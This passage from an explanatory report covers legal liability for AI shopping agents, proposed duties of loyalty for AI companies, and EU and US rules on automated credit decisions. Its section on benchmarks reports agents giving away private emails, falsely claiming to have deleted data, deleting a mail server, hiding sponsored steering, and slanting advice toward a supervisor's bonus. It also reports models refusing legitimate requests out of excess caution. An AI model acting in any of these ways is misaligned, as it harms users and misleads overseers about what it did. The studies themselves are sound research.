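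Without a mandate, the shopper's position could be worse. Under Regulation E, a transfer does not count as unauthorized if it was made by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or login, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorized. The official commentary applies this rule even when the person exceeds the authority given, and its examples are family members and co-workers. If a court treated an AI provider like a co-worker who borrowed a card, a shopper who had shared her bank login would bear the loss even if the agent had ignored a clear instruction not to buy.

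The exclusion makes sense for a co-worker, because the bank cannot know what the two people agreed and the cardholder chose whom to trust. It makes less sense when the bank can read a signed spending limit. The bank could then see that a payment above the limit was outside the agent's authority, and would be well placed to stop it.

Credit cards come under a separate law, the Truth in Lending Act, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use. But a use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A valid mandate could establish apparent authority, because it gives the shop good reason to believe that the agent may buy. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that did not arrive as agreed, but these shoes arrived as agreed.

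Both payment laws mainly address theft and processing errors. An agent's misunderstanding of its own user is neither, so the shopper's strongest complaint is against the company that supplied the agent.

### Authenticated delegation

AP2 covers purchases, but a shop, hospital or social network may also need to know whose agent it is dealing with and what that agent is allowed to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general credential that would let a service verify that its visitor is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions.

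The credential would identify the agent, the user and the limits of the task, and would be signed so that it can be verified. The researchers would build it on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems people already use to let an app read their calendar or to log in with an existing account. In their example of buying a flight, a booking service would store the user's card and enforce the spending limit. If the user instead pasted the card details into the chat and told the agent to stay within budget, the limit would depend on the model following that instruction.

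The credential could also state what an agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read text but not watch video. A medical portal gives it a patient's full record, including a specialist's video assessment, and the agent diagnoses the patient from the text alone. The doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it has not used all the information. If the credential had listed the limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

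Such a credential would have given Amazon the identification it wanted from Comet and made Comet easier to block. It would do less for the shopper who wanted a price alert. South and colleagues also propose translating everyday instructions into precise access rules, but her agent went wrong at that step. A service can correctly enforce "buy one pair for up to $200" and still allow a purchase she didn't ask for.

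### Banks, card companies and regulators in late 2026

Banks have changed their terms without waiting for these standards. Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo has treated anything an AI agent does in an account as "initiated and authorized directly by you", according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). The bank's agreement covers about 70 million digital banking customers and makes them responsible for monitoring their agents. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) reports that several large banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reports that others are rewriting their terms to ban personal agents.

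For a purchase like the shoes, Wells Fargo's clause mostly confirms what Regulation E already implies. Citibank's new terms are more questionable. They hold customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. If a hacker steals a login, Regulation E would normally protect the customer, because the customer did not give the hacker the login. Federal law also forbids banks to remove that protection by contract, so Citibank probably could not enforce such a term against a consumer whose account a hacker had emptied.

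Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that American Express is the only card company that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases, but the article does not describe the conditions. It also suggests giving an agent its own bank account with a small balance, which would limit the cost of a misunderstanding but not prevent one.

American regulators have mostly described the problem. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, has said that AI shopping changes what banks need to authenticate (PYMNTS, *Fed’s Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate*, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned in September that businesses using AI agents cannot give up responsibility for what goes wrong (PYMNTS, *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions*, 2026). That principle clearly covers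 a shop's own chatbot, but it is less clear how it applies to a company whose agent shops for a consumer.

A New York enforcement attorney went further at a banking conference in November, saying that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)). That rule would give providers a reason to prevent misreadings, which they can do more easily than a bank or a shop. But applying it would require evidence of the instructions, and in the case of the shoes the signed mandate would be misleading evidence.

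The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, could improve that evidence. It would generally require agents with authority to act for users to keep real-time records of what they do, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence from the user's request to the retailer's and payment service's records.

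## The proposal that AI companies owe users loyalty

Several scholars and a US senator want the law to make the companies behind AI agents put their users' interests first, as a human agent must. In Riedl and Desai's example, an AI agent finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The buyer had set a $500 limit. A payment record can prove that the agent stayed within that limit, but not that it took the best offer it found.

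### Why the buyer notices nothing

The item is correct, the price is within the limit and the receipt is accurate. To learn about the $425 offer, the buyer would have to repeat the search that the agent was supposed to spare them. Even then, they might attribute the difference to a price change or a careless search.

This purchase would still be wrongful under agency law, because a human agent may not take a secret benefit from a seller even if the price was fair. The remedies also go beyond the principal's loss. *Agents Aren't Agents* lists restitution of the agent's illicit profits, compensation, and forfeiture of fees that the agent earned while disloyal. Suppose the seller had paid the company a $40 commission. If the company had to refund only the $25 overpayment, it would still keep $15 even on the few sales that buyers challenged. It would lose that profit if it had to give up the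 commission.

Riedl and Desai separate this problem from the usual subject of AI alignment research, which is how to make a system do what people intend. The agent that pays $450 may have understood its user perfectly, but it served the company that deploys it. The standard computer-science picture includes only a user and an agent, so it leaves that company out.

Some products already give companies an incentive to put their own interests ahead of users'. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), discusses Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent that buys from other retailers' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. Amazon made it part of a broader shopping agent in May 2026. According to the brief, Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect the result. This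 is evidence that Amazon has the incentive and that users lack information, but it does not show that the agent has steered anyone to a worse purchase.

### The Stanford proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues use agency law as a template for a duty of loyalty, but they do not think agency law already creates one. Software cannot be the user's legal agent. They doubt that courts would treat the company as the user's agent either, because agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, and users do not control an AI company that way. Legislators or regulators would therefore have to impose the duty.

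The argument about control is open to question. Lawyers are their clients' agents even though clients do not supervise each step they take, and a user who tells a booking service what to buy instructs it in much the same way. The brief concedes that a company that claims to transact for a user has a role analogous to agency. But the Ninth Circuit's view that the shopper, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's site suggests that courts may be slow to see the software's provider as the one acting. With a statute, users would not have to win this argument.

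The duty would fall on both the developer that trained the underlying model and the deployer that offers the agent to users. It would include at least four obligations:

- **Disclosing conflicts.** The companies would have to reveal commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees and revenue sharing.
- **Not steering users.** The agent could not direct users to the company's own products or partners in ways that "materially undermine" their interests.
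- **Limiting the use of data.** The companies could use what the agent learns only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
- **Asking before high-stakes actions.** The agent would need the user's consent for certain steps, for example in financial services, but not for every step.

The obligation on data follows the rule for lawyers, who breach their duty if they trade shares using what a client has told them, even if the client loses nothing. A shopping agent's operator would likewise breach its duty by using data on customers' purchases to learn about competitors.

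The obligation on steering is weaker than the rule for human agents. The buyer in Riedl and Desai's example paid about 6% more than necessary, and a company could argue that this did not "materially" undermine the buyer's interests. A human agent who took a secret commission could not use that defence. The company would still have breached the first obligation by hiding its deal with the seller.

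A company would owe a user loyalty only when its agent acts with authority the user has delegated, and only within the delegated task. This limit follows the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, a federal law on workplace benefits, which makes people fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. A company whose agent answers history questions and books flights would owe loyalty only when the agent books flights.

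Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with sectors that already have strict rules, such as healthcare and finance. This makes the proposal easier to enact, but at first it would not cover the $450 purchase, Amazon's shopping agent, or the brief's example of a travel agent that books an expensive partner hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones.

Enforcement is difficult because a disloyal purchase is hard to detect and usually costs each user little. The brief accepts that private lawsuits would not be enough, and proposes that companies report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) harmful departures from users' instructions. Such reports could work well when an agent deletes emails against a user's instructions. But a company that profits from steering users' purchases has much less reason to report it, so regulators would probably need to test agents or inspect their records.

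### Why a disclosure might not help

Genasci Smith and colleagues object to a simpler rule that would let companies favour their partners as long as they disclosed it. They argue that disclosure protects only consumers who have the time and skill to assess it, and somewhere else to go if they dislike the terms. Assessing it is harder when an agent acts for the user, who may never see the options the agent rejected or how it chose. The user may also have let the agent act without pausing, so that it accepts a website's terms on their behalf.

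A buyer who reads "We may earn a commission" would learn that a conflict exists, but not that it has cost them $25. Most buyers would choose the $425 offer if the notice also showed it. The company therefore benefits from its deal with the expensive seller only if the notice is vague or people ignore it. People who approve a coding agent's commands out of habit probably won't read a notice about commissions carefully either.

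In the US, the FTC's endorsement guidelines might already apply. They call for businesses to disclose connections that could affect the credibility of an endorsement, but nobody knows how regulators would apply them to an agent that buys something without first recommending it. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but its AI cases in 2024 mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do.

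Disclosure is still worth requiring. Regulators, journalists and competitors can examine a company's list of paying partners even if its customers never do.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The Stanford brief, published in August, still calls it a discussion draft. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the bill is before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a senator will have to reintroduce it.

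The bill would let users appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post or change settings for them on large platforms, and would require the platforms to give the agent access on fair terms. In return, the agent's provider would register with the FTC and accept obligations to the user, which a summary of the draft by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) calls "a duty of loyalty to their user".

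According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the provider would have to avoid self-dealing, follow the user's instructions and expectations, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It could not use the user's data for advertising or profiling. Users could not waive these duties, even by accepting terms of service. The FTC could remove a provider from the register and seek penalties for each user affected. The ban on self-dealing would seem to cover the $450 purchase. Unlike the Stanford proposal, the bill is mainly about online shopping.

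The bill leaves several problems unresolved. It assumes that agents will enter platforms through a separate interface and does not address an agent like Comet that operates the user's own browser. Agents that a platform offers on its own site, as Amazon does, would come under special rules the FTC has yet to write. Genasci Smith and colleagues also point out that the bill calls for federal standards on verifying an agent's authority but doesn't require registered providers to adopt them.

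The bill also does not specify how the user, the seller, the platform and the provider should split the loss when a loyal agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a room that costs much more than they expected. If the agent's provider had no deal with the hotel, the duty of loyalty would not help the user, though the duty of care might.

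### The case against treating AI agents as agents

*Agents Aren't Agents* sets out five ways to assign the roles of principal and agent when a person uses an AI system. It rejects two of them outright.

| Arrangement | The user is | The company is | Example or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is the user's legal agent | The principal | Outside the relationship | Software cannot make agreements or bear liability |
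| The AI is a subagent | The principal | The legal agent | A subagent must be liable, and must put the user before the company |
| The company is the legal agent and the AI is its tool | The principal | The legal agent | A literary agency uses AI to pitch an author's book |
| The company deals with the user as a customer | A third party | The principal | An airline's AI agent sells the user a ticket |
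| There is no agency | A user of a tool | A supplier | ChatGPT researches fares, or Cursor updates the user's blog |

A user can infer little from the word "agent". The literary agency's software and the airline's software might run on the same model and use equally friendly language, but only the author has a representative who owes them loyalty.

The paper places Cursor in the last row, arguing that no agency exists because Cursor works under the user's name rather than its own. This reason is less convincing, because human agents often act in their principal's name, as when an employee signs a contract for a company. A better reason is that updating a blog need not involve dealing with a third party.

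The paper's main objection is that an AI agent cannot be wholly loyal to its user, because several companies also control what it does. Complete loyalty would also be unsafe, because the agent would become an "AI henchman" that obeys illegal orders. In the paper's example, a homeowner tells an AI agent to describe a house as well maintained even though it has a crack in it. A human estate agent might refuse for fear of losing their licence, but an AI agent would refuse only if someone had given it rules against fraud.

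This argument treats safety rules and commercial interests as the same kind of interference. Agency law requires an agent to follow only lawful instructions, so a rule against hiding the crack doesn't deprive the user of anything a loyal human agent would have provided. A hidden commission does deprive the user of something a loyal agent would have provided, and a company can give up the commission while keeping its safety rules.

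*Agents Aren't Agents* makes a stronger argument about contracts that narrow an agent's duties, because users of large platforms click "agree" without being able to bargain. Some professions have statutes to prevent this. California, for instance, licenses talent agencies and bars them from splitting fees with the employers who hire their clients. No similar statutes cover most of the work that AI agents do, such as managing email. Companies might also respond to liability by discarding logs, or by asking users to approve what an agent has done so that a bad result looks like the user's own decision. These are reasons to make any new duty impossible to waive, as Warner's bill would.

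The paper also warns that the analogy with human agents can mislead people. Users who hear that an AI system is their "agent" may assume it owes them loyalty and will answer for its mistakes, and so rely on it too much. The paper gives no evidence of how often this happens, and advertising probably reaches more people than legal scholarship. But the risk would remain even after a law passed. If Congress adopted the Stanford proposal for healthcare and finance only, some people would hear that AI companies now owe their users loyalty and wrongly assume that this covered shopping agents.

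### Can a company be loyal if its software is unreliable?

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, develop the same argument. They test AI agents against the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and find that current systems fail all four. One agent handed over 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other private data after a stranger called the request urgent. Another said it had deleted certain names from its memory when they were still in the text it was working from. A third reset a mail server to delete one email.

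These failures are serious but only loosely connected with loyalty. A law firm's clerk who is tricked into giving away a client's file has been careless rather than disloyal. Cheong and colleagues count such failures as disloyalty because the AI agent ends up serving a third party, although they accept that it has no motive of its own. If the duty rests on the company, it mainly concerns choices that people make, such as whether to take commissions, how to rank offers and what to do with users' data. A company can make those choices loyally even if its model is easy to fool, though it can be liable for carelessness if it releases that model.

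Cheong and colleagues favour statutes that give different duties to the different companies involved, as the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 does for advisers, brokers and others. They would also consider presumptions against whichever party holds the evidence. Their disagreement with the Stanford brief is therefore narrower than their title suggests, since both support legislation and place responsibility on companies.

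The brief does not explain how developers and deployers would share the duty. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026), a philosopher's account of what developers owe users, suggests that each duty should fall on whoever controls what it covers. In Riedl and Desai's example, this would make the deployer liable for its deal with the seller. The developer, which may know nothing about the deal, would owe loyalty only in what it trained the model to do.

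### Information fiduciaries

The debate is older than AI agents. In 2015, the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating technology companies as "information fiduciaries". Balkin argued that they should have continuing duties to their users because they collect and use so much personal data, much as a financial adviser has duties to clients whose money they handle. Later writers extended this into a duty of loyalty, hoping it would protect people better than privacy notices, which hardly anyone reads.

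Lina Khan and David Pozen published the best-known critique in 2019. Lange summarises the objections under three headings. The first is structural conflict, because a company that makes its money from advertising has to hold its users' attention and exploit their data, and its directors answer to shareholders who profit from this. It is hard to see how such a company could also put users first. The second is the difficulty of enforcement at scale, because the company has a vast number of users whose interests differ. The third is the risk of crowding out stronger measures, because legislators who have declared a company a fiduciary may see less need to limit its market power or ban some of its practices.

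Cheong and colleagues reply that agency law fits AI agents better than it fit platforms. A social network arranges information for all its users and seldom receives tasks from them, whereas a user might tell an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. A court could then ask whether the agent carried out that task in the user's interest. This is a good answer to much of the objection about scale, because the court would have a particular instruction and purchase to examine.

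The proposal does less to resolve the structural conflict between the interests of users and shareholders. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that in healthcare and finance, duties to patients and clients already coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them, which shows that a company can owe both. But doctors and investment advisers also answer to licensing boards or regulators who can end their careers, and no comparable body supervises AI companies. A company whose assistant earns its money from sellers would have much the same conflict as the platforms that Khan and Pozen criticised.

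Whether a fiduciary label displaces other reforms depends on what legislators do. Lange presents loyalty as an addition to regulation and competition policy, and the Stanford brief pairs it with a federal privacy law. Warner's bill combines a duty of loyalty with a rule that requires large platforms to admit their rivals' agents. So far, supporters of loyalty duties have still asked for stronger measures.

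### Assistants that only converse

The Stanford proposal covers agents that take actions. Two papers from 2026 argue that a company can owe users loyalty even if its system only converses with them.

Lange's argument begins with the power a developer keeps over an assistant after people have come to depend on it. The developer can change its personality, its memory or the way it responds to distress, while users cannot inspect these choices or protect themselves against them. Lange thinks the developer has a fiduciary duty because it has in effect undertaken to act in the user's interest, by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned and so invites reliance. Power alone would not create this duty, since employers have power over employees without being their fiduciaries. The developer's undertaking is stronger if the assistant offers companionship or sensitive advice, encourages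 people to reveal a lot, and keeps them coming back for months.

Under this account, a conflict of interest is a breach even if it harms nobody. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds. Fiduciary law requires her to eliminate the conflict or, if she can't, to keep it from affecting her judgment. If she can do neither, she must stop the activity.

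Whether an AI developer has a conflict of interest depends on what it trains the assistant to achieve. Training the assistant to benefit users creates no conflict. Training it to satisfy them mainly raises a question about the duty of care, because people can like advice that harms them, as users' ratings of potentially distorting conversations with Claude showed. The company becomes disloyal if it knows about this problem and leaves it alone to keep people using the product. Training the assistant to keep paying users engaged creates a conflict from the start. Lange suggests separating the staff who pursue engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, and having outsiders review the training.

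Balkin's information fiduciaries owe duties because they hold people's data. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that a company also takes on a duty of loyalty by making a chatbot behave like an understanding human adviser. Under this duty, if payday lenders had funded the company, its chatbot would have to mention this when someone asked about small-business loans. Grok might have to warn users that it is unlikely to be neutral about Elon Musk. If a conflict were serious enough, the chatbot could decline to answer.

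Erickson answers the objection that a tool cannot owe duties by saying that the companies would owe them. Another objection is that a chatbot with a duty to protect its users might become overbearing, for example by refusing to compare vapes. Erickson would let it give the information with a warning, but admits that it will take case-by-case judgment to separate harms the chatbot should prevent from risks it should let users take.

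Agency law gives these proposals little support because it seldom covers people who only advise. American investment advisers, however, owe loyalty for their advice alone. It is harder to know which conversations would create the duty. Lange's standard covers a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, customised and trusted with personal details. A very large number of users could fit that description, and neither they nor the company would know exactly when the duty began. The Stanford limit is easier to apply because an agent's log shows whether it acted.

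The Stanford limit can also treat similar cases differently. If the agent recommends the $450 offer, doesn't mention the $425 one and leaves the buyer to click "Buy", the buyer loses the same $25 for the same reason, but the company could argue that its agent never exercised delegated authority. Treating the search itself as the delegated task would cover this case without extending the duty of loyalty to every long conversation.

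### What consumer terms of service promise

AI companies could accept a duty of loyalty by contract without waiting for a statute. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted such a duty. Paying for a premium plan generally made no difference.

The consumer terms warned that answers may be wrong, told users not to treat them as professional advice, excluded warranties and capped liability. They did not expressly deny that the company was the user's agent, but these provisions had a similar effect. Some business terms did expressly deny it. OpenAI's stated that the company and its customer "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors". Such clauses are not conclusive, but they make it harder for a user to prove an agency relationship.

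Companies that sell software to law firms often agree to a limited agency role, with strict rules on confidentiality, because their customers need to protect legal privilege. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court held that a client's confidential communications can stay privileged when they pass through a non-lawyer who acts as the lawyer's agent. In 2026, a federal court in New York refused to treat material as privileged when a criminal defendant had prepared it with the consumer version of Claude and without a lawyer's direction.

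This comparison supports Greenwood's view that AI companies have made a commercial choice and could make a different one, but it does not show that consumers would pay for loyalty as law firms pay for confidentiality. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, which Greenwood wrote after a 2025 workshop, suggests that loyalty could attract customers. Yet Consumer Reports states in its user agreement that the agreement creates no fiduciary relationship with users.

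### How loyal are current models?

Greenwood also wrote a contract that requires an agent to be loyal, gave it to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and tested the model in 47 scenarios. A second model judged whether each response met the contract's standards. The first model passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. It repeatedly refused requests the user had authorised. It passed all three scenarios that tested whether payments from sellers influenced it, but three are far too few to show that it would resist such influence in general. The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, which commissioned the work, has an interest in showing that loyal agents are feasible.

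Wu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that surveyed software developers, tested 23 models on product recommendations, a situation closer to Riedl and Desai's example. Cheong and colleagues report that most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. The models also hid the sponsorship from users, and promoted payday loans when the operator instructed them to. They did this mainly by leaving things out rather than by lying. If a model will follow a company's instructions against its user's interests, training the model to be honest is not enough, and a duty on the company has a clear purpose.

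In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) examined whether an agent stays loyal to its user when it talks to someone on the other side of a deal. In one example, a woman asking $15,000 for her car tells her agent that she would accept $12,000 but that it must not reveal this. A buyer then asks for her lowest price and threatens to leave. The agent fails if it reveals the figure, gives in to the pressure or hints that she is eager to sell. It also fails if it becomes so guarded that it won't help the seller herself, for example by refusing to summarise her own notes.

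The full benchmark has 75 such tasks, and Li and Shi ran 36 of them on 13 models, with and without instructions to be loyal. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of cases, three failed in 54% to 75%, and one fell between these groups. The three worst models gave away secrets in only 3% of conversations, compared with 12% for the nine best, but they refused legitimate requests in 67%. Their high failure rates therefore mostly reflect excessive caution rather than disloyalty.

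Li and Shi tried instructions and further training, and found that reducing leaks tended to increase refusals, and vice versa. They tested models including GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, so newer ones may do better. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills by phone. The benchmark measures whether a model is loyal to its user when dealing with an outsider, so a model could score perfectly while favouring sellers who pay its provider.

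A model can also be loyal to the wrong person. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models to advise a fictional company on whether to cut spending on research or marketing. A document showed that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company reached a profit target. In some trials the company was on course to reach the target, and in others it was $30,000 short, so a cut would secure the bonus. The models were told to be objective, and two sentences in their instructions stated whether they reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

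When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget, compared with increases of 3.5 points for those reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. Models showed no such effect for an equipment purchase that did not count towards the target. The difference between the chief executive and auditor groups was borderline significant (p = 0.065), but the evidence was stronger when the chief executive group was compared with the other two combined (p = 0.027). A follow-up experiment with four models supports the main finding. The shortfall raised the recommended cut by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and by 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

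The effect varied widely among the eight models, most of which were small or old by late 2026. Five responded clearly to the chief executive's bonus, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini did not. A generic notice about the conflict of interest did not eliminate the effect.

A human analyst in this position would owe loyalty to the company rather than to the chief executive, because the chief executive is also an agent of the company. Five of the models slanted their advice towards the person they reported to without being asked to. Telling a model to "be loyal" without saying to whom could make this worse.

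## The SCHUFA ruling: when a score counts as a decision

Unlike a loyal shopping agent, which would work for the person who uses it, a credit score describes one person for the benefit of another, usually a lender. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court papers, after the private credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing such a score can itself be a decision about the person, even though it is the lender who refuses the loan.

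SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely someone is to behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. The agency assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group has. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method. It refused to list the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

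Lenders generally cannot explain an agency's score because they don't have the details, though the judgment does not record what the lender told OQ. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Court had never interpreted that article before, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

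### The three conditions in Article 22

The Court treats Article 22's restriction on automated decisions as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

The Court divided the article into three conditions. The first is that there must be a *decision*, a word the GDPR does not define. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, but also says that a decision "may include a measure" that significantly affects someone. The Court found the term broad enough to include a calculation of creditworthiness.

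The decision must also rest *solely on automated processing*. SCHUFA's scoring met this condition because software calculated the score from personal data. Finally, the decision must have a *legal or similarly significant effect*. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score is too low, the bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that calculating a score is already a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way.

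The Court applied the second condition to the score, not the refusal. SCHUFA can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee reads the score and signs the refusal letter. The employee's work matters only to the third condition, because a bank that often lends to people with poor scores does not draw strongly on those scores.

### The gap between the agency and the lender

SCHUFA had argued that any harm to an applicant comes from the lender's independent decision, according to the National Law Review. The Court replied that this reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the score would be a preparatory step outside the limits in Article 22, and two companies could avoid those limits by dividing the work between them. Applicants also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but they could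 not use it against SCHUFA, which would not have made the decision. They might be able to use it against the lender, but the lender would not have the information.

This is a strong argument for regulating credit agencies, but a weaker one for calling a score a decision. A legislature could close the gap by requiring companies that build scoring systems to give lenders what they need to explain a refusal. Colorado's new statute does roughly that, but a court interpreting the GDPR could not add such a duty.

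The ruling also makes an agency's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score is a decision if the bank refuses nearly everyone below a certain number, but may be only information if the bank studies each application. SCHUFA could require lenders by contract to consider other evidence, but because it does not see the applications, it would have to trust them to comply.

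The ruling puts the duty to comply with Article 22 on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender", as the data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The agency therefore needs one of the three exceptions. German law permits scoring under certain conditions, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because the German provision regulates the use of scores and not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

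On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems to credit agencies, since both often prepare the basis for a decision (DataGuidance's *Hamburg*). On this reasoning, software that ranks 500 job applicants for a manager who reads only the top 20 applications could be deciding about the other 480.

The wording of Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The digital rights group EDRi opposed the changes because it thought they would weaken the safeguard. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text in the Council, where member states negotiate, appeared to have dropped them. The Council was still revising its text in May 2026, according to its *Digital Omnibus* note (2026).

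### What Dun & Bradstreet Austria added on explanations

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much an applicant may learn about the logic of a score, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes. The Court answered that question on 27 February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused the contract to a customer known as CK because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

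The Court held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The agency doesn't have to disclose its algorithm, which would probably have done little to help her understand what she needed to know, how someone with a good score could fail the check.

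The word "actually" excludes the kind of answer SCHUFA gave OQ, a general outline of how scoring works. The ruling also requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret to submit the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides (MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings* (2025)), rather than simply refuse, as SCHUFA did.

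### British, Californian and Colorado tests

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

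*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what makes human review meaningful. The reviewer must understand the system's limitations, consider the relevant data, have authority to change the outcome and act before the decision takes effect. This must happen for every decision, not just in occasional spot checks. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, but the manager makes the decision to issue a warning because they review the data first.

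The guidance also states that software makes no decision of its own when it merely applies a rule that a person has set. The ICO's examples in *What is ADM?* (2026) suggest that a bank could not rely on this point by setting a rule such as "refuse anyone below 600". In one example, an insurer converts drivers' social media posts into a risk score and bases their premiums on it. The ICO counts this as automated decision-making unless a person is meaningfully involved, because the score itself is an evaluation of the driver.

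California's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that to count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. If the rules apply, the business must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human reviewer.

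Colorado's law starts on the same day, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a broader 2024 law that had never taken effect. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a system needs only to "materially influence" a decision, so the law can apply even if a person makes the final decision. The system's output must be more than a *de minimis* (trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or recommending.

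After a refusal, the organization has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the system played. The applicant can also request review by a trained person who looks at the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The right to review applies only as far as review is "commercially reasonable". Applicants cannot sue under the statute, because the attorney general enforces it.

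The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two ways to define a *de minimis* factor. The first covers only factors with a trivial impact, while the second allows a larger impact as long as independent factors played a "significantly larger role". Both versions presume that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output about the person and the outcome matched that output. The organization can rebut the presumption with evidence.

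According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the October draft adopted the second definition and kept the presumption. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer may indeed reach the same conclusion as the software for independent reasons, but the organization knows what its reviewer did and the applicant does not, so it makes sense for the organization to supply the proof.

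### A clerk who follows the score in 95 of 100 cases

Suppose a bank clerk handles 100 loan applications. An outside agency's score passes 80 applicants and fails 20, and the clerk's decision matches the score in 95 cases.

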